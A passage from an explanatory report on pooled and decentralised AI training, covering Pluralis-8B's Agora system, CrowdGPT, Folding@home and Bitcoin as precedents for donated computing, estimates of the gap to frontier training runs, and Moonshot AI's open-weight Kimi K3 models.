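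Another Bittensor project has since started training a larger model on much smaller machines. Macrocosmos, which runs subnet 9, splits a model with 100 billion parameters into 16 stages, so each participant needs only a single A100 chip. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* reports training at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data-centre system. Macrocosmos describes this as an early run, so it is evidence that a model of that size can be trained across the internet, but not yet that the trained model will perform well.

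## Pluralis-8B and CrowdGPT: training on home computers

Each participant in Covenant-72B needed roughly eight data-centre chips, because every node had to hold the whole model. The owner of a gaming computer usually has one graphics card, with perhaps 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory. The start-up Pluralis Research built its training system, Agora, for such owners. Agora uses pipeline parallelism, which splits the model so that each participant holds only a small piece. In May and June 2026, Pluralis used Agora to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, partly on other people's graphics cards.

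### Experiments before Agora

Volunteers had already trained a small model over home connections five years earlier. *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov et al., 2021) describes how 40 people lent 91 machines, many of them part-time, to train sahajBERT, a Bengali language model. Every machine held the whole model and calculated gradients at its own speed. Once the group had processed enough text for one large batch, the machines averaged their gradients and updated the weights, so a slow machine contributed less but didn't hold up the others. The model had only about 18 million parameters, a ten-thousandth as many as BLOOM, so a machine could upload a full set of gradients in about ten seconds at 60 megabits per second.

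Several of the same researchers then worked on models too large for one machine. In *SWARM Parallelism* (2023), Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues split a model's layers into stages and gave copies of each stage to several machines. A batch can go to any available machine that holds the next layers, so when one machine drops out, another takes its place.

Pluralis built on both projects, but it is a company, not a volunteer group, and had raised $7.6 million by March 2025 (Weiss, 2025, *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*). It started from Hivemind, the open-source library behind the 2021 experiments. Snewin writes in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that the company, given its limited resources, could not have built its own software without Hivemind.

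In September 2025, more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards took part in Node0, Pluralis' first public run. They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 36.6 billion tokens, according to the company's *What is Agora?*. Connections failed so often that some machines could exchange updates with only a tenth of the others holding the same layers. The later Pluralis-8B run processed about 14 times as much text with far fewer machines.

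### How Agora divides a model

In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe splitting Pluralis-8B's 32 layers into seven stages. The first stage, the head, turns tokens into lists of numbers and runs six layers. The five body stages run four layers each. The tail runs the last six layers, predicts the next token and measures the error. Each machine holds one stage, and several machines hold copies of the same stage.

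Programs called trainers pass data between the machines. A trainer needs no graphics card and holds none of the model. It sends a passage of 4,096 tokens to a machine in the head, collects the result, sends that to a machine in the next stage, and continues to the tail. Then it goes back through the same machines in reverse order, so that each can calculate the gradients for its own layers. Trainers give more work to faster machines and skip any that stop responding. Each trainer handles one passage at a time, so Pluralis-8B needed 745 trainers to keep the machines busy.

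The results that pass between stages would normally be far too large for a home connection. Pluralis-8B represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers, so one passage comes to 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. A typical body-stage machine needed less than 0.3 seconds to process a batch. Agora shrinks the transfer about a hundredfold by requiring whatever the layers add to a token's list to be a combination of the same 51 or so patterns, which every machine has. The sender transmits only how much of each pattern to use, and the receiver rebuilds the full list exactly.

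No information is lost in transmission, but the restriction applies to the model itself. An unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion parameters instead of 8.6 billion. Snewin reports that an earlier Pluralis paper found similar performance with and without the restriction at around 8 billion parameters. It is unknown whether that would hold for a frontier-scale model.

The copies of each stage drift apart as they train, as they do in DiLoCo. Every 20 steps, the machines that hold them average 5% of their weights, choosing a different 5% each time, so they cover the whole stage once in 400 steps. The averaging happens in the background while training continues. When the average arrives, a machine applies it as a correction:

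new weights = current weights + (group average − the machine's weights when averaging began)

This way the machine keeps what it has learned in the meantime. Because the copies differ a little between rounds, a passage also has to return through the machines that first processed it. In a test on a 1-billion-parameter model, the prediction error after 8,000 steps was about 0.4 higher when passages returned through other copies, a large difference.

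Anyone could apply to join, but a central admission service, the Authorizer, decided who got in. It required a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of RAM, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. It checked that the applicant was running an unmodified copy of the software, assigned the machine to the stage that needed it most, and issued a credential that expired unless the service renewed it. A newcomer usually spent its first 500 steps catching up before its weights counted towards the average. At about 50 seconds a step, this took about seven hours.

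Checking a computer's software when it joins is a weaker defence than Covenant AI's Gauntlet, which tests whether each update improves the model. Someone who controls a computer may be able to deceive a check that runs on it, and Snewin calls the similar check in Node0 a weak form of verification. In May 2026, the month the run began, Pluralis' *Overview* listed defence against participants who deliberately disrupt training as future work.

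### Why larger models need less bandwidth, up to a point

Avraham and colleagues argue that this kind of training becomes easier as models grow. Suppose a stage has *L* layers, each *d* numbers wide, and Agora compresses the signal between stages by a factor of *c*. The computing for each token grows with *L* × *d*², because a layer's weights form grids about *d* numbers on each side. The signal for each token is just one list, *d* ÷ *c* numbers long. The amount of computing per number sent is therefore proportional to:

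(*L* × *d*²) ÷ (*d* ÷ *c*) = *L* × *d* × *c*

Doubling a model's width halves the bandwidth a machine needs for each FLOP it contributes. Wider models may also compress better. The 1-billion-parameter test model needed 40 patterns for a width of 2,048, while Pluralis-8B needed only 51 for a width of 5,120. Avraham and colleagues don't generalize from these two models. They add that a fixed network delay matters less when each machine calculates more before sending data.

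The averaging traffic also grows with the model, since 5% of a larger stage is more data. But each step takes longer too, so the machines have proportionately more time to send it.

All of this assumes that *L* doesn't fall as the layers get wider, which requires each machine to hold a larger piece of the model. Once a home graphics card's memory is full, *L* × *d*² can't grow, and a wider model means fewer layers per machine. *L* × *d* then falls as *d* rises, so the machine needs more bandwidth per FLOP unless compression improves enough to make up for it.

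The largest Llama 3 model, for example, has 126 layers that are each 16,384 numbers wide. If each home card could hold one layer, it would do about a fifth less computing per number sent than Pluralis-8B's four-layer stages did, at the same compression. Each passage would also have to travel through 126 stages and back instead of seven. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that adding stages means more trips between trainers and machines and more records for the network to track. Larger stages also have a drawback, because a newcomer must download more before it can start.

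The other way to use more machines is to add copies of each stage, but this is limited because the copies have to stay similar enough for their average to be useful. Pluralis-8B's tail was the slowest stage, but the engineers kept it at 16 machines because they expected the harm from extra drift between copies to outweigh the gain in speed. In tests on the smaller model, training slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of the expected machines completed an averaging round.

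Pluralis has since changed how machines find each other and pass on their results. To test the new design, it trained Pluralis-13B on 62.4 billion tokens in September 2026, using about a fifth of the computing that Pluralis-8B took. Machines now send results directly to the next stage instead of through a trainer. They also find each other through a central directory on the company's servers, according to Pluralis' *Training Architecture*. In the earlier run, the directory was spread across participants' machines, and lookups took about ten times longer once contributors joined. The company seems to have accepted more central control in exchange for reliability.

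### What happened in the Pluralis-8B run

Pluralis-8B trained for 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, on about 500 billion tokens of educational web text. Contributors connected 330 nodes during the run, but only about 60 at a time. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures, including machines that left and came back. Training speed still held fairly steady at 170,000 tokens per second. When a large group of machines left at once around step 40,000, the prediction error rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps.

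For every trillion operations that the pooled cards could theoretically perform, the run processed 4.2 tokens. That is 63% of what a similar-sized model achieves on H100s in a data centre. Cards in the body stages, where contributors took part, were busy less than half the time on average, partly because Pluralis kept more of them than it needed so that departures wouldn't slow the run. Cards in the head and tail stages were busy more than 80% of the time.

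Bandwidth above the minimum made no difference to a contributor's output. Delay seemed to matter more. Machines with the longest delays completed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest, but they also tended to have slower cards, so delay alone doesn't explain the gap.

The model's quality is harder to judge. Avraham and colleagues evaluate it by its training error, not its scores on standard tests, because they wanted to show that the system worked rather than to produce a leading model. A comparison run in an ordinary cluster reached a slightly lower error, but covered only the first 27,000 of 60,000 steps. It used the same restricted layers and sparse averaging, so the comparison isolates the effect of unreliable machines and does not measure the effect of those compromises.

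The run also stopped at step 60,000 of a planned 154,900. Developers normally shrink the weight updates as training goes on, and models often improve a good deal when the updates become very small. Pluralis's updates were still at more than 60% of their peak setting when the run stopped, so the same model could probably have reached an error lower than its final 2.41.

### Whose computers they were

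Pluralis owned many of the machines in the run. It supplied all the computing for the first 5,000 steps, before opening the run to the public, and it alone ran the head and tail throughout.

| Stage | Pluralis machines | Contributors' machines | Combined peak speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 8 | 0 | 4,030 |
| Five body stages | 20 | about 60 | 27,658 |
| Tail | 16 | 0 | 8,061 |

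The speeds were measured when the run was at its fastest. Pluralis' head and tail alone provided 30% of the total. If its body-stage machines used the same cards, the company provided about 56% and contributors about 44%. Its share was much larger at first, with Pluralis' public dashboard showing 92% around when the run opened. The dashboard also listed all the trainers as the company's own. Only Pluralis machines calculated the averages, because if a contributor left partway through, the others would not have received that part of the result.

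Not all of the contributors' machines were home computers either. Of their nodes, 55% used gaming cards (the RTX 4090 and 5090), 22% used L40S cards, which are made for data centres, and the rest used workstation cards. By late June the L40S was the most common card in the run. Half the machines had more than 500 gigabytes of RAM, which is typical of a server, and even the minimum of 80 gigabytes would exclude most gaming computers.

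Some of these machines were probably rented. Pluralis' *Agora Client* directs contributors to instructions for running the software on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and advises them to choose a machine in North America to keep delays short. Pluralis argues that an idle gaming card costs its owner nothing but electricity, but people who rent a cloud machine to donate it are in effect donating money. So Pluralis-8B is good evidence that consumer cards can train a model over the internet, but weaker evidence about how much spare computing people have at home.

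The contributors appear to have been unpaid. Pluralis' *Running Agora* describes a setup that asks for a Hugging Face access token and, optionally, an email address, but not for a cryptocurrency wallet or bank details. The dashboard gave each contributor a score and a rank. Avraham and colleagues thank 176 node operators, many of whom they don't know, and say the operators saw the importance of the effort. If the contributors were unpaid, Pluralis-8B is closer to volunteer computing than Covenant-72B was, although a company designed it, ran it and supplied a large share of the machines.

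The cap of 60 contributors, not a shortage of volunteers, limited the run's size. The Authorizer received more than 3.3 million requests to join, from 612 internet addresses, and rejected 99.98% of them, nearly always because the run was full. Most of these requests were automatic retries by software. About a third of the addresses got in at least once, typically after waiting several hours.

### The distance to a frontier run

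By the rule of six, Pluralis-8B took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP to train, less than half as much as INTELLECT-1 and about a nineteenth as much as Covenant-72B. Its speed shows how far this is from the frontier:

6 × 8.6 billion parameters × 170,000 tokens per second ≈ 8.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

At that rate, the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 would take about 1,800 years. If everyone had been let in, and each of the 612 addresses had supplied one typical contributor's machine for the whole run, the combined computing power would have been about five times as large, cutting the time to roughly 350 years.

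The project would need 2,400 times the computing power of Pluralis-8B to finish within nine months, the longest run that Epoch AI considers sensible. With the same mix of machines, that means about 250,000 running day and night. The project may not find enough people willing to lend suitable machines. Organising the machines would also be a problem, because even a pipeline with 126 stages would have about 2,000 copies of each stage, while Pluralis-8B never had many more than 16. Avraham and colleagues show that the bandwidth could suffice for larger models, but not that thousands of copies could train together without drifting apart. Their experience with the tail suggests this would be difficult.

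Home machines may be better suited to reinforcement learning, where they only have to generate attempts at a task. *RL Post-Training on Macs* (Miahi) describes a Pluralis experiment in which 14 Macs in Paris, Zurich, Dublin and Toronto generated attempts using an existing model with 8.3 billion parameters, while a single data-centre chip did the training. The model learned to answer biomedical questions by searching research papers, and its success rate on new questions rose from 29% to 63%. INTELLECT-2 divided the work in the same way, and both projects depended on someone else having pretrained the model.

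### Owning a model that nobody can download

Pluralis wants future models to be "owned by the collective" that trains them, as a solution to the free-rider problem that any open model has. Bittensor pays participants in tokens, but Pluralis would have them keep the model inside the network. Users would send requests to it, and income from that use could go back to the people who trained it, according to the undated introduction *What is Pluralis*.

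Splitting the model into stages is a start, because no contributor needs to hold all of it. But someone could join one stage after another, save the weights each time and eventually collect a full set. Long and colleagues (2025), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose preventing this by regularly scrambling the pieces in a way that cancels out. Say one machine multiplies its input *x* by a grid of weights *A*, and the next machine multiplies the result by *B*. The network picks a random grid *R* that has an inverse, gives the first machine *AR* and the second *R*⁻¹*B*, and the answer stays the same:

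*x* (*AR*) (*R*⁻¹*B*) = *xAB*

The network keeps replacing *R*, so pieces saved before and after a replacement don't fit together. A group with machines in every stage could still save a matching set at the same moment, so the method also requires that no such group exists.

Pluralis was in that position during the Pluralis-8B run, because it had its own machines in all seven stages and saved copies of the weights every 500 steps. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights, which is true of an ordinary contributor but not of Pluralis. They present unextractable weights as an extension of Agora, and the settings they list for Pluralis-8B don't include the scrambling, so contributor ownership is still only a plan.

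The plan also conflicts with what people usually mean by an open model. Avraham and colleagues say their approach could lead to "open-source frontier training", and the training code is public. But a model with unextractable weights is not an open-weight model. Nobody could run it privately, study its internals freely or adapt it without the network's cooperation, and nobody could shut it down alone. Linux developers who fall out with the project's leaders can take the code with them, whereas someone who owns part of an unextractable model would have to leave without it. If all the machines holding one stage of the model left, that stage would be lost unless the network had found a way to keep backups without giving anyone the whole model.

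Someone would also have to decide who may use the model, what to charge and how to divide the income. The essay *Pluralis is a bet that AI needs a protocol not another lab* points out that governance has to deal with the possibility that "no one may fully possess the model". Contributors who share the income would be more like small investors than volunteers, and their return would depend on customers choosing their model over commercial models and free open-weight ones. The prospect of income could attract far more computing power than goodwill does, but only if people expect the model to be good enough to earn money.

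### CrowdGPT

CrowdGPT is much closer to the popular idea of volunteers training an AI together. It is an unpaid project that asks people to contribute their own computers to training a shared open model. Its code comes from a developer using the name Vxtzq. Its first model has about 658 million parameters, according to CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, less than a tenth as many as Pluralis-8B. The same page also gives a figure of 502 million, which matches the same design with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens instead of 152,000 and is probably left over from an earlier version.

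In August 2026, CrowdGPT's published weights were still random. The project had released them so that every participant could start from the same file, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. It warned that the model could not yet produce coherent text. Around 2 December, the project's server failed because sudden attention had brought in more people than it could handle. Pluralis' admission service had managed about 100,000 requests a day by keeping almost everyone waiting, but Pluralis had a company's engineers and budget.

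A better server would let more people take part, but training a model of this size hardly requires them. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one of the graphics cards in Pluralis-8B's head stage could complete in about three days at the speed it reached there.

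## Folding@home and Bitcoin: how much computing could be pooled

A training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 250,000 home machines for nine months, and no AI project has gathered even a hundredth of that number. But in the spring of 2020, volunteers ran Folding@home's protein simulations on about 280,000 graphics cards. The project is the best available evidence of how much computing people will donate, and for how long.

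### A million devices in three months

Vijay Pande's laboratory at Stanford University launched Folding@home in October 2000. Proteins fold into particular shapes and keep flexing afterwards, and drug designers want to know how they move. According to *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009), one processor of the time could simulate about a nanosecond of this motion a day, so simulating a few microseconds would have taken a decade or more. The researchers released their program as a screen saver that anyone could download. In about 12 months, more than 40,000 people contributed 10,000 processor-years. *Folding@home* (Voelz, Pande and Bowman, 2023) reviews over twenty years of this approach, which has led to more than 200 scientific papers.

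By early 2020, Folding@home was down to about 30,000 active devices. It then turned to the coronavirus and grew to over a million in less than three months. In *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) suggest that people who felt helpless were glad of something to do. They estimate that the network peaked at 1.01 exaFLOPS, or about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, five times the peak speed of the fastest supercomputer at the time. The volunteers' machines simulated a total of a tenth of a second of protein motion. The simulations showed the virus's spike protein opening much wider than it had in experiments, and revealed more than 50 hidden pockets that a drug might target.

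Most of the volunteers soon left. According to Gardner's *Folding@home* (2023), the network had 50,000 computers in May 2023. By October 2025 its speed was about 25 petaFLOPS, 1% of the highest figure its website had shown in 2020. In *Historical TFLOPS stats* (2025), a discussion on the project's forum, one participant estimated that there were 8,000 to 12,000 active users, counting anyone who finished at least one job in a week. Another, muziqaz, blamed the first electricity bill, after which "everyone just ran away". That is only an impression, but the timing fits. The remaining volunteers still do useful work, including simulations of a protein involved in many cancers, according to Folding@home's *Happy 2026! (belated)* (2026).

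### Why protein simulation splits into separate jobs

Computers can't easily share one long protein simulation, because each step starts from the atom positions that the previous step produced. A step covers about four millionths of a nanosecond, so simulating a millisecond takes about 250 billion steps in a row. Folding@home's researchers avoid this problem by running thousands of short simulations from different starting shapes. They count how often the protein moves from one shape to another, and use the counts to build a Markov state model, which is a map of the shapes and the probability of each move between them. From this map they can work out how the protein behaves over much longer periods than any one simulation covers.

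Each short simulation is a separate job, called a work unit. A volunteer's machine downloads one, works on it for tens of minutes to a few days, and contacts the server again only when it has finished. If a machine goes offline, the server sends the same job to another, and the remaining machines don't have to wait.

The coronavirus work did include one part in which later jobs depended on earlier ones. To find good starting shapes for the spike protein, the researchers ran 22 short simulations at a time on Microsoft's cloud, picked the most promising shapes and started the next round from those. Volunteers' machines then simulated 57 times as much motion as the cloud had.

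In pretraining, nearly every step depends on the one before, so the nearest AI equivalent to a work unit is an attempt at a task in reinforcement learning. Volunteers have already trained a strong Go program, Leela Zero, this way. It learned by playing against itself, and volunteers' computers ran over ten million of those games between 2017 and 2021, according to *GPT@home*, an essay by Gensyn, a start-up that is building a network for pooled training.

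### What Folding@home's computing could have trained

Suppose that someone solved this problem and could use all of Folding@home's computing for pretraining. Epoch AI starts from the highest speed on the project's website, 2.43 exaFLOPS, and assumes a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 4% of the computing used to train Grok 4, but over 40 times as much as Covenant-72B took. It is about as much as was used for GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3, which were frontier models in 2023 and 2024.

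The website's figure is probably too high for this purpose. It counts every device that returned work over a long period (50 days, according to a participant in the forum thread *Statistics (not the usual...)*), whereas Zimmerman and colleagues counted devices over three days. Folding@home's headline speeds are also in "x86-equivalent" FLOP, which count the operations an ordinary processor would need to do a graphics card's work. In the cards' own operations, the peak Zimmerman and colleagues measured was about 0.53 exaFLOPS. A hundred days at that speed would give 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a hundredth of Grok 4's total. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Zimmerman and colleagues deliberately assumed a low speed for each card.

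These estimates do not account for the time chips sit idle during training. Even in purpose-built data centres, Meta used only 38% to 43% of its chips' peak speed for Llama 3, and OpenAI 32% to 36% for GPT-4, according to Gensyn. At 40% of peak speed, Epoch AI's total falls to about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixtieth of the total for Grok 4.

Modern gaming cards are much faster than those of 2020 at the low-precision arithmetic that AI training uses, so the number of cards Folding@home gathered that year is more encouraging than their speed. If 280,000 volunteers came back with cards like those in Pluralis-8B, their combined peak speed would be about that of 100,000 H100s. But they would need to own such cards and leave them running for most of a year, and Folding@home's surge faded much sooner than that.

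### The case for a larger pool

Optimists about pooled training start from the number of chips in the world. Long (2024) argues in *Decentralized Training Looms*, an essay published by Pluralis, that an open network could assemble several orders of magnitude more computing power than any single owner. Chips spread across homes don't need a data centre's cooling, which Long puts at about 40% of its running costs, and some could sit next to cheap sources of power such as landfill gas. Individual chips can be slow, or in use for their owners' other tasks, as long as the whole network is fast.

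Long doesn't think pooled training has to be cheaper than a company's either, because most users choose the best model. If the largest network produces it, the extra cost is spread over a lot of use. Long also rejects the objection that a network is worthless until it is enormous, because a small one can adapt existing open models to narrow jobs, such as imitating a particular voice, and grow from there.

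Gensyn also expects idle chips to outnumber those in any data centre, but doubts people will donate enough of them. Volunteers pay for their own hardware and electricity, which "naturally caps their scale". Gensyn would rather pay people in cryptocurrency, and points to Ethereum, whose network at its peak used about 70 terawatt-hours of electricity a year to run several million graphics cards.

Ethereum is a better precedent than Folding@home for how many graphics cards people will connect to a network. But its miners did it for money, and each card searched for a winning number on its own, without waiting for results from other cards. Mining also required far less memory per card than training a large model does. Ethereum ended mining in 2022, which freed the cards for other uses, though many are now several generations old.

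Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalent AI chips worldwide in December 2025, with less than 2% of them in the largest data centre. It thinks a significant fraction of the total could be idle for long periods, but doesn't estimate how much. It expects pooled projects to reach only part of that idle capacity. Most of these chips belong to companies that bought them for data centres. An owner with spare H100s can rent them out for about $2 an hour each, so donating them means giving up that income.

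### What the leading companies already use

A few AI developers use a large share of that stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity each of five developers was using at the end of 2025, whether it owned the chips or rented them:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
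| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million, nearly two-fifths of the worldwide total. Only part of that computing goes into training. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and training and the other half to serve users. But its total capacity grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025.

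Folding@home's record speed of 2.43 exaFLOPS equals the peak speed of about 2,500 H100s, based on Gensyn's figure of 99 exaFLOPS for 100,000 H100s. A million H100s would reach 990 exaFLOPS, about 400 times Folding@home's record, so a claim that spread in June 2026 was wrong that home PCs supplying a few exaFLOPS would match them. Protein simulation needs more precise numbers than AI training does, so the two speeds aren't strictly comparable, but Long, an optimist, found a similar gap using a more precise format. By Long's count, the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to have by the end of 2024 would reach 350 exaFLOPS, compared with 1.2 for Folding@home in March 2020.

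Nearly 3 million home PCs like the ones contributors connected to Pluralis-8B would match the computing power of a million H100s if they all ran at full speed.

### Memory, electricity and rent

Many home machines would be of little use for training a large model. A participant on the forum described many of Folding@home's remaining volunteers as using "very minimal older hardware". Such hardware can handle a small work unit, but a machine that trains part of a model has to hold that part in memory.

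Long argues that memory is less of an obstacle than it seems, because one layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes only about 2 gigabytes. That counts just the weights, at 2 bytes each. Training takes about 12 bytes per parameter, so the same layer needs 12 gigabytes before any text goes through it. A layer of the largest Llama 3 has about 3.2 billion parameters and needs 39 gigabytes, more than any gaming card in Pluralis-8B had. A network could split such a layer between cards, or keep part of it in the computer's ordinary memory, but both mean moving more data. Long also points out that an Apple M3 Max laptop chip can use 128 gigabytes of memory and draws about 100 watts, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes and draws 700. The comparison leaves out arithmetic speed, and the H100 is much more than seven times as fast.

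Mixed hardware causes trouble even when every machine has enough memory. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, describe problems that can arise when universities pool their spare chips. If every site gets the same amount of work, fast sites sit idle while slow ones finish. Combining gradients from chips that use different number formats can introduce errors that nobody notices, and campus firewalls often block incoming connections. Their software handles several of these problems, but they had tested it only on models of up to about a billion parameters. They list keeping people contributing among the unsolved problems.

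Donors would also have to pay for electricity. A gaming computer that draws 500 watts for nine months uses about 3,300 kilowatt-hours, which costs $560 at a typical American household price of 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Running 250,000 of them would take 820 gigawatt-hours, more than two and a half times the electricity that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and would cost $140 million. The project would not have to pay for chips, but the donors' electricity alone would cost more than a quarter of the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4's whole training run at rental prices.

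Owners could instead earn money from an idle card. If computing power sold at the same price everywhere, a card with a third of an H100's speed would earn about 70 cents an hour, or $4,600 over nine months. Actual earnings are probably much lower, since a home computer has less memory and may go offline at any time. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* describes the pay as close to the minimum wage, which can't be literally true, because a whole H100 rents for less than that. It also says the business has not been proven profitable.

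These companies mostly use home graphics cards to run small open models for customers, which is easier to divide among machines than training. One of them, Salad, lists more than 60,000 consumer cards active each day, about a quarter of the number needed for a training run like Grok 4's. Salad pays the cards' owners, while a volunteer project would have to persuade people like them to take on a harder job without pay.

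### What Bitcoin's miners show

Long writes that Bitcoin miners used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, some 70 times what Meta's 350,000 H100s would draw. Long compares watts because mining involves no floating-point operations, the arithmetic counted in FLOP. Optimists often cite Bitcoin as proof that an open network can outgrow any company, but its specialised chips can't train a model because they only repeat a single calculation, guessing numbers until one fits.

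Bitcoin is therefore evidence of how much investment an open network can attract. Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost about $30 billion to build, based on the cost of mining equipment and its buildings at IREN, a Bitcoin mining company. The same sum would pay for an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times Grok 4's total. If an open network for AI training could attract that much investment, it could afford a frontier run.

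But investors in Bitcoin mining get a much simpler deal than investors in a shared model would. The network automatically pays new coins to whoever finds a valid number, which anyone can check with one quick calculation. Checking a training update takes far more work and is less certain, as Covenant AI found. A miner can also start with one machine and earn coins without coordinating with anyone. A coin is worth the same whether or not some company has faster computers, whereas a model loses much of its value when a better one comes out.

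Large Bitcoin miners are businesses, not volunteers. Bitcoin's lead over the companies training AI has also shrunk since Long wrote in 2024, from about seventyfold to ninefold when measured against OpenAI alone, which was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, more than the estimated cost of all the equipment Bitcoin's miners have accumulated.

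### When pooled runs could catch up

In December 2025, Epoch AI put the largest pooled runs at about a thousandth of the frontier. They had been growing extremely fast, by a factor of 600,000 since 2020, or about 20 a year. The frontier was growing about fivefold a year, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four:

years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5)

By this calculation, a 1,000-fold gap would take five years to close. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which implies a gap of about 2,000-fold. Either way, pooled runs would not catch up before about the end of 2030, even if both trends held.

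The trend in pooled runs is unlikely to last that long, because five years at that rate would multiply them by 3.2 million. Epoch AI's own estimates leave much less room. Judging by Folding@home and Bitcoin, it expects that pooled networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and that longer runs could raise the increase in training compute to between 50- and 5,000-fold. It concludes that the current growth could last three to six years, but at 20-fold a year the room would run out sooner:

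| | Folding@home as the limit | Bitcoin as the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Room for growth in training compute | 50-fold | 5,000-fold |
| Time until it runs out | 1.3 years | 2.8 years |
| Growth of the frontier in that time | 8-fold | 97-fold |
| Remaining gap | about 160-fold | about 20-fold |

After that, the gap would widen again for as long as the frontier kept growing faster. These figures count only FLOP, and pooled training is also somewhat less efficient per FLOP.

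Epoch AI may also overstate the speed of pooled training. It estimates that Covenant AI's network runs at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about a 300th of what a leading data centre can achieve in training. But dividing the total computation used to train Covenant-72B by the three months it took gives an average of about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which is closer to a 5,000th of the data centre's speed.

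Growth seems to have slowed sharply in 2026. Staying on trend would have required a pooled run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year. Covenant-72B, which came out in March, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and Pluralis' two models used much less. One year may not be representative, and a larger run may be under way. But if the largest training runs overall have kept growing at the same rate since Grok 4, the largest now uses about 10,000 times as much computing as Covenant-72B did.

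## Open models from companies and public institutes

Anyone can download models far more capable than Covenant-72B, but volunteers did not make them. In early December 2026, the strongest was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) puts it about three months behind the best closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. Universities and non-profit institutes also train open models. They usually publish more of their work than companies do, including the training data, but their models are much smaller.

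### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is Kimi K3, released in July, with much more post-training. K3 uses about 104 billion of its parameters for each token.

Moonshot has not disclosed how much computing either model took. For K3's pretraining, it has not published the number or type of chips, the chip-hours or the amount of text, as a Chinese explainer, 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, points out. It did publish the amount of text for an earlier model. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of six. If Moonshot had trained K3 on the same amount of text, the total would be:

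6 × 104 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is twenty times as much as Covenant-72B took and a fiftieth of Grok 4's total. Moonshot may well have used more text for K3 than for K2, but it is very unlikely to have used the 800 trillion or so tokens needed to match Grok 4 in pretraining, which is more than fifty times what it used for K2. Post-training adds an unknown amount. Moonshot created 51 million temporary computing environments for training or testing K3 on tasks, and K3.1 Pro's post-training was larger still.

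K3.1 Pro is therefore probably not a frontier-scale model, though its abilities are close to the frontier. This is mildly encouraging for smaller groups because it suggests that a developer can get fairly close without a record-sized training run. Better methods are part of the reason. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives Moonshot's estimate that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its computing as K2 did.

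A training run of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $10 million at Grok 4's price per FLOP, but becoming able to train such a model costs more. When a rumour put the cost of a K2 version at $4.6 million, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, replied that the figure wasn't official and that the real cost includes "exploration, failed experiments, and endless iteration" (Zhang, 2025).

K3's weights are public, but according to 许 (2026), in *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”*, Moonshot kept back the training data, the models that scored K3's answers during post-training and parts of the training system. Under K3's licence, a business that sells access to models must make a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. Very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". K3.1 Pro has its own licence. Willison (2026) praises Moonshot for calling K3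 "open weight" and never "open source".

Few people could run K3 at home. At 2 bytes per parameter, one copy of the weights takes up 5.56 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 70 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Compressed copies need less memory, but still far more than a gaming computer has.

Moonshot built K3 partly on other people's work, though it did not invite outsiders to help train it. K3 compresses its working memory using a method that DeepSeek published with its V2 model, and it spreads work among its parts using a refinement of DeepSeek-V3's method. Moonshot in turn published its own improvements and some of its software, under a licence that lets competitors use them. Like the firms that fund Linux development, the Chinese companies can each start from the designs and code the others have released, but each still pays for its own training runs.

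### How to measure the gap

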